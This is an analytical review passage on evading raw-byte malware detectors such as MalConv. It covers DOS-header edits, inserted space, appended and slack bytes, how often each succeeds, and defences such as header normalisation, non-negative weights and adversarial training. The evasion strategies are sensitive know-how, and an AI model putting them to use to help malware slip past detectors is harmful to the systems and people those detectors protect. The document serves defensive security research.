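| Edit | Region | Bytes under the attacker's control | Effect on MalConv | Effect on the FireEye networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial DOS | Unused part of the DOS header | 58 | Effective | Largely ineffective |
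| Full DOS | Everything before the PE signature except MZ and the pointer | 118–290 | Effective | Substantially lower detection |
| Extend | The same region, enlarged | 630–4,386 | Very effective | Very effective |
| Shift | New space before the first section | 1,024–4,096 | Less effective | Very effective |

Changing the 58 bytes that defeated MalConv was not enough to evade the other architecture. Editing the whole region before the PE signature did affect it, and Demetrio and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned spurious correlations there. In a file with a pointer value of 232, this region includes the stub and the Rich header, and the edit covers 226 bytes. Coull and Gardner had found that the same architecture associates a Rich header with benign software. Erasing that header should therefore raise the malware score, so the new bytes must do more than erase it, perhaps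 by imitating it or producing some other benign cue.

Enlarging the DOS region also pushes the real headers deeper into the file. They keep everything Windows needs, but the checksum and the directory entries are no longer where they were in the training files. Adding 512 bytes to the 64-bit example file from the first section moves the PE signature from byte 232 to byte 744. MalConv's first window then contains only the DOS region, which the attacker controls apart from six bytes, and the PE headers begin at position 244 of the second window. The evasion could come from the new bytes, the displaced headers or both. Enlarging the region with zeros and leaving the old bytes unchanged would measure the effect of the displacement alone.

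In the Shift attack, the gradient at the inserted bytes was mostly zero, so the gradient-based search had little to follow. Max pooling could explain this, because it produces a zero gradient in any window that doesn't currently have the maximum activation for any filter. Demetrio and colleagues instead take it as a sign that MalConv concentrates on the header and that the rest of the file has little influence. However, a search that used only scores evaded MalConv through the same space, so those bytes could change the output.

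Attacks without access to the target's internals did worse in most cases. With 3,000 submissions per file, only Shift lowered the networks' detection rates by much, while Full DOS and Extend made slow, roughly steady progress. When bytes were optimised on one network and tried on another, Extend and Shift worked to some degree against every raw-byte network. Full DOS transferred well to MalConv, even from the FireEye networks, but Partial DOS hardly transferred at all. No transferred attack affected the decision trees, for which these bytes influence only a few of 2,381 features.

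Demetrio and colleagues call the transfer of Full DOS to MalConv another empirical proof that MalConv focuses on the header. The transfer is decent evidence that MalConv is unusually sensitive to the region before the PE signature, since nobody had tuned the bytes to that model. Full DOS doesn't change the PE headers, so the result doesn't show whether MalConv relies on them.

### What a successful evasion proves

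A successful evasion proves that some values of the edited bytes lower the score enough to avoid detection, but it doesn't prove that the original values contributed to the malware verdict. MalConv's design gives a reason to distinguish these claims.

The 58 bytes supply 464 of the 4,000 numbers in the first window. In a 64-bit program, that window also contains the whole optional header if the pointer is 236 or less. Changing the DOS bytes can therefore alter a filter's response to a meaningful field, even if the attacker leaves that field unchanged.

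The gates make this especially easy. Suppose a pattern in the optional header gives a filter an ungated response of 4, and the gate's input is 2.2. The gate is then 0.9 and the filter's output is 3.6. If new DOS bytes lower the gate's input to −2.2 without changing the ungated response, the gate falls to 0.1 and the output to 0.4. Another window may then supply the filter's largest value, but if none comes close to 3.6, most of the evidence from the optional header is lost. Changing the DOS bytes can therefore reverse the verdict, even though in ordinary files with identical DOS headers they only add a constant to the gate's input and don't help separate malware from benign software.

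This is an inference from the architecture, and nobody has shown that it accounts for the 52 files. The new bytes could instead increase the activation of a filter that counts toward "benign", without changing the response to the optional header. Or the original DOS bytes may have counted as evidence of malware in some files, as a literal reading of the attribution map would suggest.

Evasion through 58 bytes evidently depends on choosing the values well. Some evidence suggests that arbitrary damage to the first window is not enough. Bytes that Demetrio and colleagues had optimised on another network had almost the same effect on MalConv as random noise when only 58 were changed. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, an ordinary MalConv detected 99.7% of the malware after 10% of the bytes throughout each file were corrupted, slightly more than before.

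The failure of Partial DOS against the FireEye network fits the idea that shared windows matter. The network's first-layer filters each cover 11 bytes, so any window that includes one of the 58 edited bytes ends by byte 69. In a normal file, these windows end before the PE headers, so the edit can interfere with the processing of those headers only in later layers. But this network also takes a shorter input and combines its evidence differently, so filter width may not explain the whole contrast.

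A few controls would separate the explanations:

- Make an equally large optimised edit elsewhere, in a code window that also supplies the largest value for several filters. If 58 bytes of code work as well as 58 bytes of DOS header, MalConv is fragile in general and the header is nothing special.
- Move the PE headers out of the first window with neutral filler, take the score of that file as the new starting point, and then edit the DOS header. An attack that still works can't depend on disturbing the neighbouring fields within the same window.
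- Record each filter's largest value before and after the attack. Falling values in filters that count toward malware would point to lost evidence, and rising values in filters that count toward "benign" would point to evidence that the attacker created.

The choice of code window matters in the matched edit. Most studies compare the DOS header with bytes at the end of the file, which can't separate the effect of the region from the effects of the number of bytes and of whether the window had any influence to begin with.

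### Restoring a standard DOS header

Demetrio and colleagues write that the attack would not fool a human expert, because the expert could easily replace the DOS header with a normal one. Scanning software can do the same before it passes a file to the network.

Let $N$ be the operation that overwrites the 58 bytes with standard values, and $f$ the network. If $x'$ is the file $x$ with any changes whatever to those bytes, then $N(x') = N(x)$, and therefore

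$$f(N(x')) = f(N(x))$$

Preprocessing removes the effect of the attacker's chosen bytes, even if the attacker used gradients to choose them. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) generalises this idea by describing certifiably robust detectors as a preprocessing function followed by a monotonically increasing function. Preprocessing alone is enough to protect against changes to the 58 header bytes.

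*Adversarial EXEmples* extends the repair to everything between the pointer and the PE signature. The scanner only reads its copy of the file, so it can delete those bytes instead of blanking them, and the PE signature then starts at byte 64 in every file. This would also undo most of an Extend attack, because it removes the inserted bytes and returns the headers to a fixed position, though a few altered sizes and offsets would remain. The result resembles the input that Raff and colleagues gave to their header-only networks.

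Demetrio and colleagues suggest detecting space inserted before the first section by checking whether the section begins where the headers end. Ordinary files also have filler there, so a scanner can't require an exact match. It would have to allow for the file alignment and remove only what goes beyond it.

After the repair, a malware author can still change the easily forged fields in the PE headers, the slack bytes and the overlay. The repair also does not improve the other evidence the network uses. A model that recognises Microsoft's files rather than benign files in general will still do so when the DOS header is clean.

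Repairing files by removing the Rich header would discard evidence that helps detect ordinary malware, because clean files have that header more often than malicious ones. The network would also need retraining on repaired files, or its input would differ from its training data. Both problems should be small if only the 58 bytes are repaired, because those bytes vary so little between files.

Both studies propose the repair, but neither measures its effect. Doing so would also serve as an occlusion test of the DOS header, with about the most natural replacement bytes available. If MalConv were as accurate on unmodified files after the repair as before, its accuracy wouldn't depend on the DOS header, even though changes there can alter its verdict.

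### Newer networks

The only recent figure for a header attack alone on a raw-byte detector comes from Canale in November 2026. The DOS-header attack succeeded on one of 1,000 malicious files (0.1%) that a newly trained MalConv had detected. Canale explains the low rate by the DOS header's 0.8% share of the attribution. This explanation is weak because attribution describes the file's original bytes, which an attack replaces.

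The training files are another possible explanation. Canale's malware comes from SOREL-20M, whose publishers altered the headers to stop the programs from running. Dasgupta and Osman had tried the same collection on the public copy of MalConv and got nearly the opposite result. The model classified most of the malware as benign before any attack, and most of the rest evaded it after a single round of changes to the DOS header. They suspected the altered headers were responsible and left the collection out of their experiments.

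If Canale's training files still carried the alteration, every malicious file had a mark in its PE headers that benign files lacked. A network could learn to treat that mark as near-perfect evidence of malware, and editing only the DOS header would not remove it. This would also fit the finding that the first 4 KB are enough to classify the files. The attack might then succeed much more often on malware with its original headers.

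Saturated scores could also help explain why the attack failed. Canale's MalConv gave scores above 0.999 to 18% of the benign files from a toolchain (a set of compilers and related tools) that was absent from its training data, so extreme scores are common with this network. If the malware scored so close to 1 that the gradient vanished, the search would have failed for the same reason as on Dasgupta and Osman's 100% files. Resistance to header changes is also weak evidence of what a detector has learned, since this one withstood the attack but still misclassified harmless software from an unfamiliar toolchain as malware.

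*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detectors trained on the same EMBER files. The attacks modified 5,000 unpacked malicious programs, with up to 500 submissions per file and no access to the networks' weights. They included Full DOS, insertion before the first section, and injecting material from benign programs. The robustness score, scaled from 0 to 1, is the area under the curve of detection rate against the number of changed bytes.

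| Detector | Robustness | Best smoothed variant |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| FireEye network | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Decision trees on extracted features | 0.80 | not included |

A smoothed variant classifies many altered or partial copies of a file and takes a majority vote. It did worse than the plain network in both cases, although Ponte and colleagues attacked the smoothed variants only with files optimised against other detectors.

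These scores are nearly useless for judging header changes, because they combine all the attacks and the largest injections run to several megabytes. Even on a 1 MB scale, a Full DOS edit of roughly 300 bytes would occupy only 0.03% of the axis. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that much of the FireEye network's advantage may come from reading just 100 KB, since a lot of the injected material falls outside its input. The study reports header results for one detector, a network that reads files as images, which failed against both Full DOS and insertion before the first section. It gives no separate header result for MalConv.

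The most direct way to teach a network to withstand such changes is adversarial training, which adds altered versions of the malware, correctly labelled, to the training data. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes this as an effective defence against the early byte-level attacks and notes that newer attacks alter a program's control flow instead. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing time. Ponte and colleagues left it out of their comparison because the fastest published method had needed 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files.

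*RoMA* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, and tests it on a related task, assigning malware to the hacking group behind it. The model was a newer version of MalConv. Without a defence, its accuracy fell from over 90% to below 2% under a strong gradient attack. With RoMA's adversarial training, it stayed above 80%, more than twice the accuracy of the next-best method. The undefended figure probably overstates how easy it would be to evade a detector, because here the attack succeeds if the model picks any wrong group, whereas malware evading a detector must be classified as harmless.

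The attack in that study edits the DOS header, 1 KB before the first section, the slack bytes and up to 100 KB at the end of the file. When the full 100 KB is appended, the 58 editable bytes in the DOS header are less than 0.1% of what the attacker controls. The network may have learned to withstand changed headers, or it may have learned mostly to ignore the other three regions. Repeating the attack on the trained network while changing only the DOS header would show which.

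## Evasion by appending bytes

An attacker can also add bytes after the last section of a malicious file without changing the existing ones. Windows doesn't load these bytes as part of the program, so the program runs as before, unless it is one of the few that read data from the end of their own file. A raw-byte model processes the added bytes like any others if they fall within its input limit.

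### How added bytes can outweigh the rest of the file

MalConv keeps only each filter's largest value over all windows. If $m_k$ is that value for filter $k$ and the added bytes fill a set of windows $W$, the new value is

$$m'_k = \max\Big(m_k,\ \max_{t \in W} h_k(t)\Big) \ge m_k$$

Added bytes can therefore raise a pooled value but can't lower one, apart from small effects at the end of the file, where they replace padding. All the evidence of malware stays in place, so if the file evades the network, the added bytes must have raised pooled values that lower the malware score.

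Suppose a network has only two filters. Filter M raises the malware score and filter B lowers it. The score is $\sigma(6m_M - 6m_B - 1)$.

| Window | Filter M | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Headers | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Code | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Added bytes | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Without the added bytes, the pooled values are 0.90 for filter M and 0.30 for filter B, and the score is $\sigma(2.6) = 0.93$. The added bytes leave filter M's value at 0.90 but raise filter B's to 0.95, which lowers the score to $\sigma(-1.3) = 0.21$. Random bytes would probably not change the score, because their window has no effect unless filter B's value there exceeds 0.30.

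Pooling discards positions, so swapping the values of the header and code windows would leave both scores unchanged. The attack works equally well whether the evidence of malware came from the headers or the code.

Appending bytes does not affect files longer than the input limit, because the network cuts them off before the added bytes. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018) found that 13% of a sample of 200 malicious files exceeded MalConv's 2 MB limit. The FireEye network reads only 100 KB, so the cut-off protects many more files, regardless of what the network learned.

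### How often the attacks succeed

Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, split 13,195 Windows programs, 9,195 of them malicious, into two halves. They trained a MalConv with a 1 MB input limit on one half and attacked 200 malicious files from the other, repeating this for three random splits. When they appended up to 10,000 bytes, chosen by following the gradient, 60% of the malicious files evaded detection. They report that MalConv's accuracy fell by over 50%, although the added bytes made up less than 1% of its input. But 10,000 bytes is 5% of the size of a 200 KB program.

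Random bytes were not very effective. In one successful attack that Kolosnjaji and colleagues examined, the optimised bytes were mostly a few repeated values, which fits the idea that the added windows have to match particular patterns. The network was weak, however. It was trained on only about 6,600 files and detected 84.7% of malware on average, with a standard deviation of 11.7 percentage points across the splits.

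They also measured the gradient at every position and found it much larger at the beginning of a file. They concluded that changing the opening bytes would probably evade MalConv more often than appending bytes. They attributed the difference in gradient to file length, since every file has content at the start, while later positions often hold only padding. File length can explain a gradual decline over hundreds of kilobytes, but not a sharp drop just after the headers, because nearly all programs extend past that point. The finding is therefore compatible with header reliance but is weak evidence for it.

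Kreuk and colleagues (2018) developed a similar attack independently, and later papers report its success rate as 99% or 100%. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, repeated it on a MalConv trained on two million files, so their result is more informative than one from a small collection. Of 1,000 malicious files, 95.4% evaded the network. The other 4.6% had scores that rounded to exactly 1, so the attack had no gradient to follow. The success rate stopped rising once the appended bytes exceeded a quarter of the file's size.

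### The effect of the training set

Suciu and colleagues compared three copies of MalConv. The first was trained on the smallest set, 8,598 files meant to imitate the set that Kolosnjaji and colleagues had used. The second was the public copy trained on EMBER, and the third was trained on 12.5 million files. For each copy, they attacked 400 malicious files that it had detected, all under 990,000 bytes. Their main attack adjusts the added bytes in a single step along the gradient rather than repeatedly.

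| Added bytes | Small set | EMBER | 12.5 million files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 71% |

Appending random bytes never succeeded against any copy. This also shows that added length alone doesn't make MalConv rate a file as more benign, at least up to 10,000 bytes.

The copy with the most training data was the easiest to evade. Suciu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on more data learns more about byte sequences, so a single gradient gives the attacker more information. They attribute the attack's failure against the copy trained on the small set to overfitting, and that copy was only 73% accurate on the large test set. The network that Kolosnjaji and colleagues evaded 60% of the time was also trained on a small collection, so the 1% evasion rate may reflect the limits of a one-step attack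 rather than a safer network. But when Suciu and colleagues tried Kolosnjaji's repeated-step attack, it never succeeded. One difference was that Kolosnjaji's network used ordinary zero bytes as padding instead of a special symbol.

Class balance may also matter. Malware made up 53% of the small set but 18% of the large one. A network trained mostly on benign files needs more evidence to call a file malicious, which could make evasion easier. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of dataset size.

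Suciu and colleagues trace the vulnerability to MalConv's architecture, which "does not encode positional information". Enough added bytes can therefore displace the original file's values in the pooling. The two-filter example agrees with this, except that the added windows need to displace only the values that matter for "benign", and the evidence of malware can remain unchanged.

### Slack bytes

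Suciu and colleagues used the same one-step method on slack bytes, the unused filler after a section's content. On the EMBER copy, the attack succeeded for up to 15% of files and changed 291 of 2,103 slack bytes on average. On the copy trained on 12.5 million files, it succeeded for up to 28% of files and changed 1,117 of 1,930 slack bytes on average.

Changing slack bytes was more effective per byte than appending new ones. Changing 1,005 slack bytes evaded the detector trained on the large dataset 27% of the time, compared with about 20% for appending the same number. Suciu and colleagues explain that a slack byte shares its 500-byte window with existing code or data, so the attacker can build on that content instead of filling the whole window. Appending reached higher evasion rates overall because an attacker can append more bytes than the slack space holds.

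Slack attacks are harder to interpret, though, because changing bytes inside an existing window can both add evidence for "benign" and reduce a filter's response to malicious content in that window. Appending leaves nearly all existing windows unchanged, so it is the cleaner test of how MalConv weighs evidence.

### Do these attacks show that MalConv relies on headers?

Appending bytes can evade MalConv without changing the headers. (Fleshman and colleagues' version changes them slightly, because it adds an unused section, which needs an entry in the section table.) This counts against a common explanation for the attacks, that MalConv's output depends mostly on superficial header patterns and little on the program. If a malicious-looking header determined the classification, the file would still be classified as malicious however many bytes were appended. The success of these attacks shows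 that evidence for "benign" can outweigh evidence of malware wherever either is located.

Suciu and colleagues also tested the headers more directly by appending the opening bytes of benign files, including their headers, to malicious ones. They expected these bytes to be influential because Raff and colleagues had found many of MalConv's strongest activations in the headers. With 10,000 appended bytes, only 2% of files evaded the copy of MalConv trained on EMBER, and 1% evaded the copy trained on the large dataset. The rate was 9% for the copy trained on the small dataset, which they again attribute to overfitting.

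The window boundaries weaken this result as evidence against header reliance. A copied header lines up with MalConv's windows as an ordinary header does only if it begins at a multiple of 500. A file with the default alignment and no overlay has a length that is a multiple of 512, and only one in 125 such lengths is also a multiple of 500. Unless the experiment corrected for this, most of the copied headers were shifted relative to the windows and may have produced quite different filter responses from an ordinary header. The low success rate shows that copying benign header bytes to an arbitrary position does not reliably evade detection, but it can't rule out that header bytes matter in their usual position.

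Another observation from the same study does limit the role of headers. In the sample of 200 malicious files, 79% of the windows that supplied MalConv's pooled values were in the first 500,000 bytes of the input. The other 21% were far beyond any ordinary header, although some of them may have held only padding.

Header reliance could still make appending easier. If the headers supply only modest evidence of malware and the code adds little, an attacker has less to outweigh. Malicious files whose scores depend mostly on headers should then need fewer added bytes to evade detection than files whose scores depend on code. Testing this would require measuring both header reliance and the number of added bytes needed for evasion in the same files, which none of these attack studies did.

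### Weights that can only count toward malware

If added bytes work by supplying evidence for "benign", a network that can't use such evidence should resist them. Fleshman and colleagues tested this by forcing MalConv's weights to be zero or positive. In the simplest case, a linear classifier with features $x \ge 0$ calls a file malicious when

$$w \cdot x \ge |b|, \qquad w \ge 0$$

where $|b|$ is a fixed threshold. Every feature either raises the sum or leaves it alone, and a file with no suspicious features counts as benign. In MalConv, added bytes can only raise the pooled values, so if the later layers turn higher values only into higher malware scores, adding bytes can't help.

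With the defence, the share of files that evaded the network fell from 95.4% to 0.6%. The network could still use headers, but nothing in a file could count as evidence for "benign", so the drop strongly supports the proposed mechanism. It isn't quite conclusive, because the restricted network was trained separately and may also have used the headers differently.

The remaining 0.6% came from padding. Malicious training files were shorter on average than benign ones, and both versions of MalConv had learned to treat the padding symbol as slight evidence of malware. Added bytes replace padding, which removes that evidence. These cases were all small files that the attack had roughly doubled in size, and random bytes evaded the network just as well. Fleshman and colleagues propose fixing the padding symbol's embedding at zero.

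The restriction reduced MalConv's accuracy on unmodified files from 94.1% to 89.4% and the share of malware it detected from 97.2% to 88.8%, while precision (the share of flagged files that really are malicious) barely changed. Patterns typical of benign software therefore make an ordinary MalConv more accurate. The same restriction on an n-gram model reduced accuracy from 95.5% to 91.1% and stopped the attack completely. Without the restriction, 41 short byte sequences were enough to make the n-gram model classify every malicious file as benign.

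A later paper, *Mal2GCN* (2021), disputes how secure the restricted MalConv is, citing three studies that evaded it by appending bytes. It attributes this to the embedding layer, since a higher byte value needn't produce higher embedding numbers. That matters when an attacker replaces existing bytes, but when bytes are added, pooling already guarantees that values don't fall, except in windows that previously contained padding. The embedding layer alone therefore can't explain large-scale evasion.

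A faulty copy is another possible explanation. Gibert and colleagues point out that the version released for a public evasion competition used a softmax output, which computes the probability of malware from the difference between the malware and benign scores. The network can therefore lower that probability by raising the benign score, even if it has no negative weights. They also failed to reproduce Fleshman and colleagues' results, so the 0.6% figure has not been independently confirmed.

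*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proves that a detector is robust if attackers can only increase its feature values and higher values never lower its score. MalConv's pooled values meet the first condition when attackers append bytes, provided that padding has no influence.

### Training on altered files

Adversarial training, by contrast, still lets the network use evidence that a file is benign. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained MalConv on files with optimised bytes appended. The attack's average success rate fell from 84% to 30%. Detection of unmodified malware also fell, from 96% to 90%, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of benign files.

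Training on random added bytes reduced the attacks' success rate only to 79%. Evidently, learning to discount the patterns an attacker would choose helped, while exposure to longer files alone did little. But when the training files included larger additions, detection fell to 17% and the attacks became more successful.

*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of that computation with a method called GreedyBlock, in large part because the altered files don't have to run. GreedyBlock uses integrated gradients to find the blocks of a file with the most attribution and overwrites them with misleading bytes. The method also uses dropout to discourage the network from depending on a few bytes. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against the most robust network from each kind of training, by how much it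 lengthened the file.

| Training | 1% longer | 3% longer | 5% longer | Unmodified malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 90% | 95% | 96% |
| With appended bytes | 19% | 37% | 50% | 87% |
| With appended bytes and two attacks on code | 9% | 21% | 33% | 91% |
| GreedyBlock | 8% | 15% | 17% | 96% |

The GreedyBlock result is probably somewhat optimistic, because Lucas and colleagues picked the best of 375 networks by attacking the same 100 malicious files on which they report its success rate. Even so, the difference from ordinary training is large, and all four networks have MalConv's windows and max pooling. The lack of positional information makes evasion by appending possible, but how often it works depends heavily on what the network has learned.

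A newer result also suggests that resistance needn't reduce accuracy. In the 2025 *RoMA* experiments on attributing malware to hacking groups, Sun and colleagues made the network much harder to mislead while slightly raising its accuracy on unmodified files, from 90.1% to 91.0%.

### Classifying many partial or noisy copies

*RS-Del* (2023) applies randomised smoothing to MalConv by deleting random bytes from copies of a file and taking the majority verdict. Gibert and colleagues report that for 91% of files, the verdict is correct and comes with a probabilistic guarantee that no change of up to 128 bytes can alter it. That limit is far below the 10,000 bytes in the append attacks. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) adds noise to the embeddings instead. On unmodified files, accuracy fell only from 98.70% to 98.33%, but the share of malware detected fell from 99.26% to 97.11%. The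 attack in that study corrupted random bytes, so the results don't show how well the method resists appended bytes chosen by an attacker.

Gibert and colleagues' chunk-voting version of MalConv is more informative about the mechanism, though it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Each chunk gets one vote, however benign it looks, so an attacker needs many benign-looking chunks rather than a few extreme ones. Adding chunks also doesn't change the votes of the original ones. If $n_m$ chunks vote for malware and $n_b$ for benign, adding up to $n_m - n_b$ chunks can't change the verdict.

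A 235 KB malicious file might have 460 chunks, of which 400 vote for malware and 60 for benign. Malware leads by 340 votes and ties count as malware, so the attacker would need to append at least 341 benign-looking chunks, or about 175 KB. Appending 10,000 bytes would add only about 20. The headers have only two of the votes, so appending enough bytes can evade even a detector that hardly depends on headers.

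Some attacks in Ponte and colleagues' *EXE-Bench* are much larger, injecting megabytes of data into a malicious program. One megabyte fills about 2,000 chunks, roughly six times the number needed here if every chunk looks benign.
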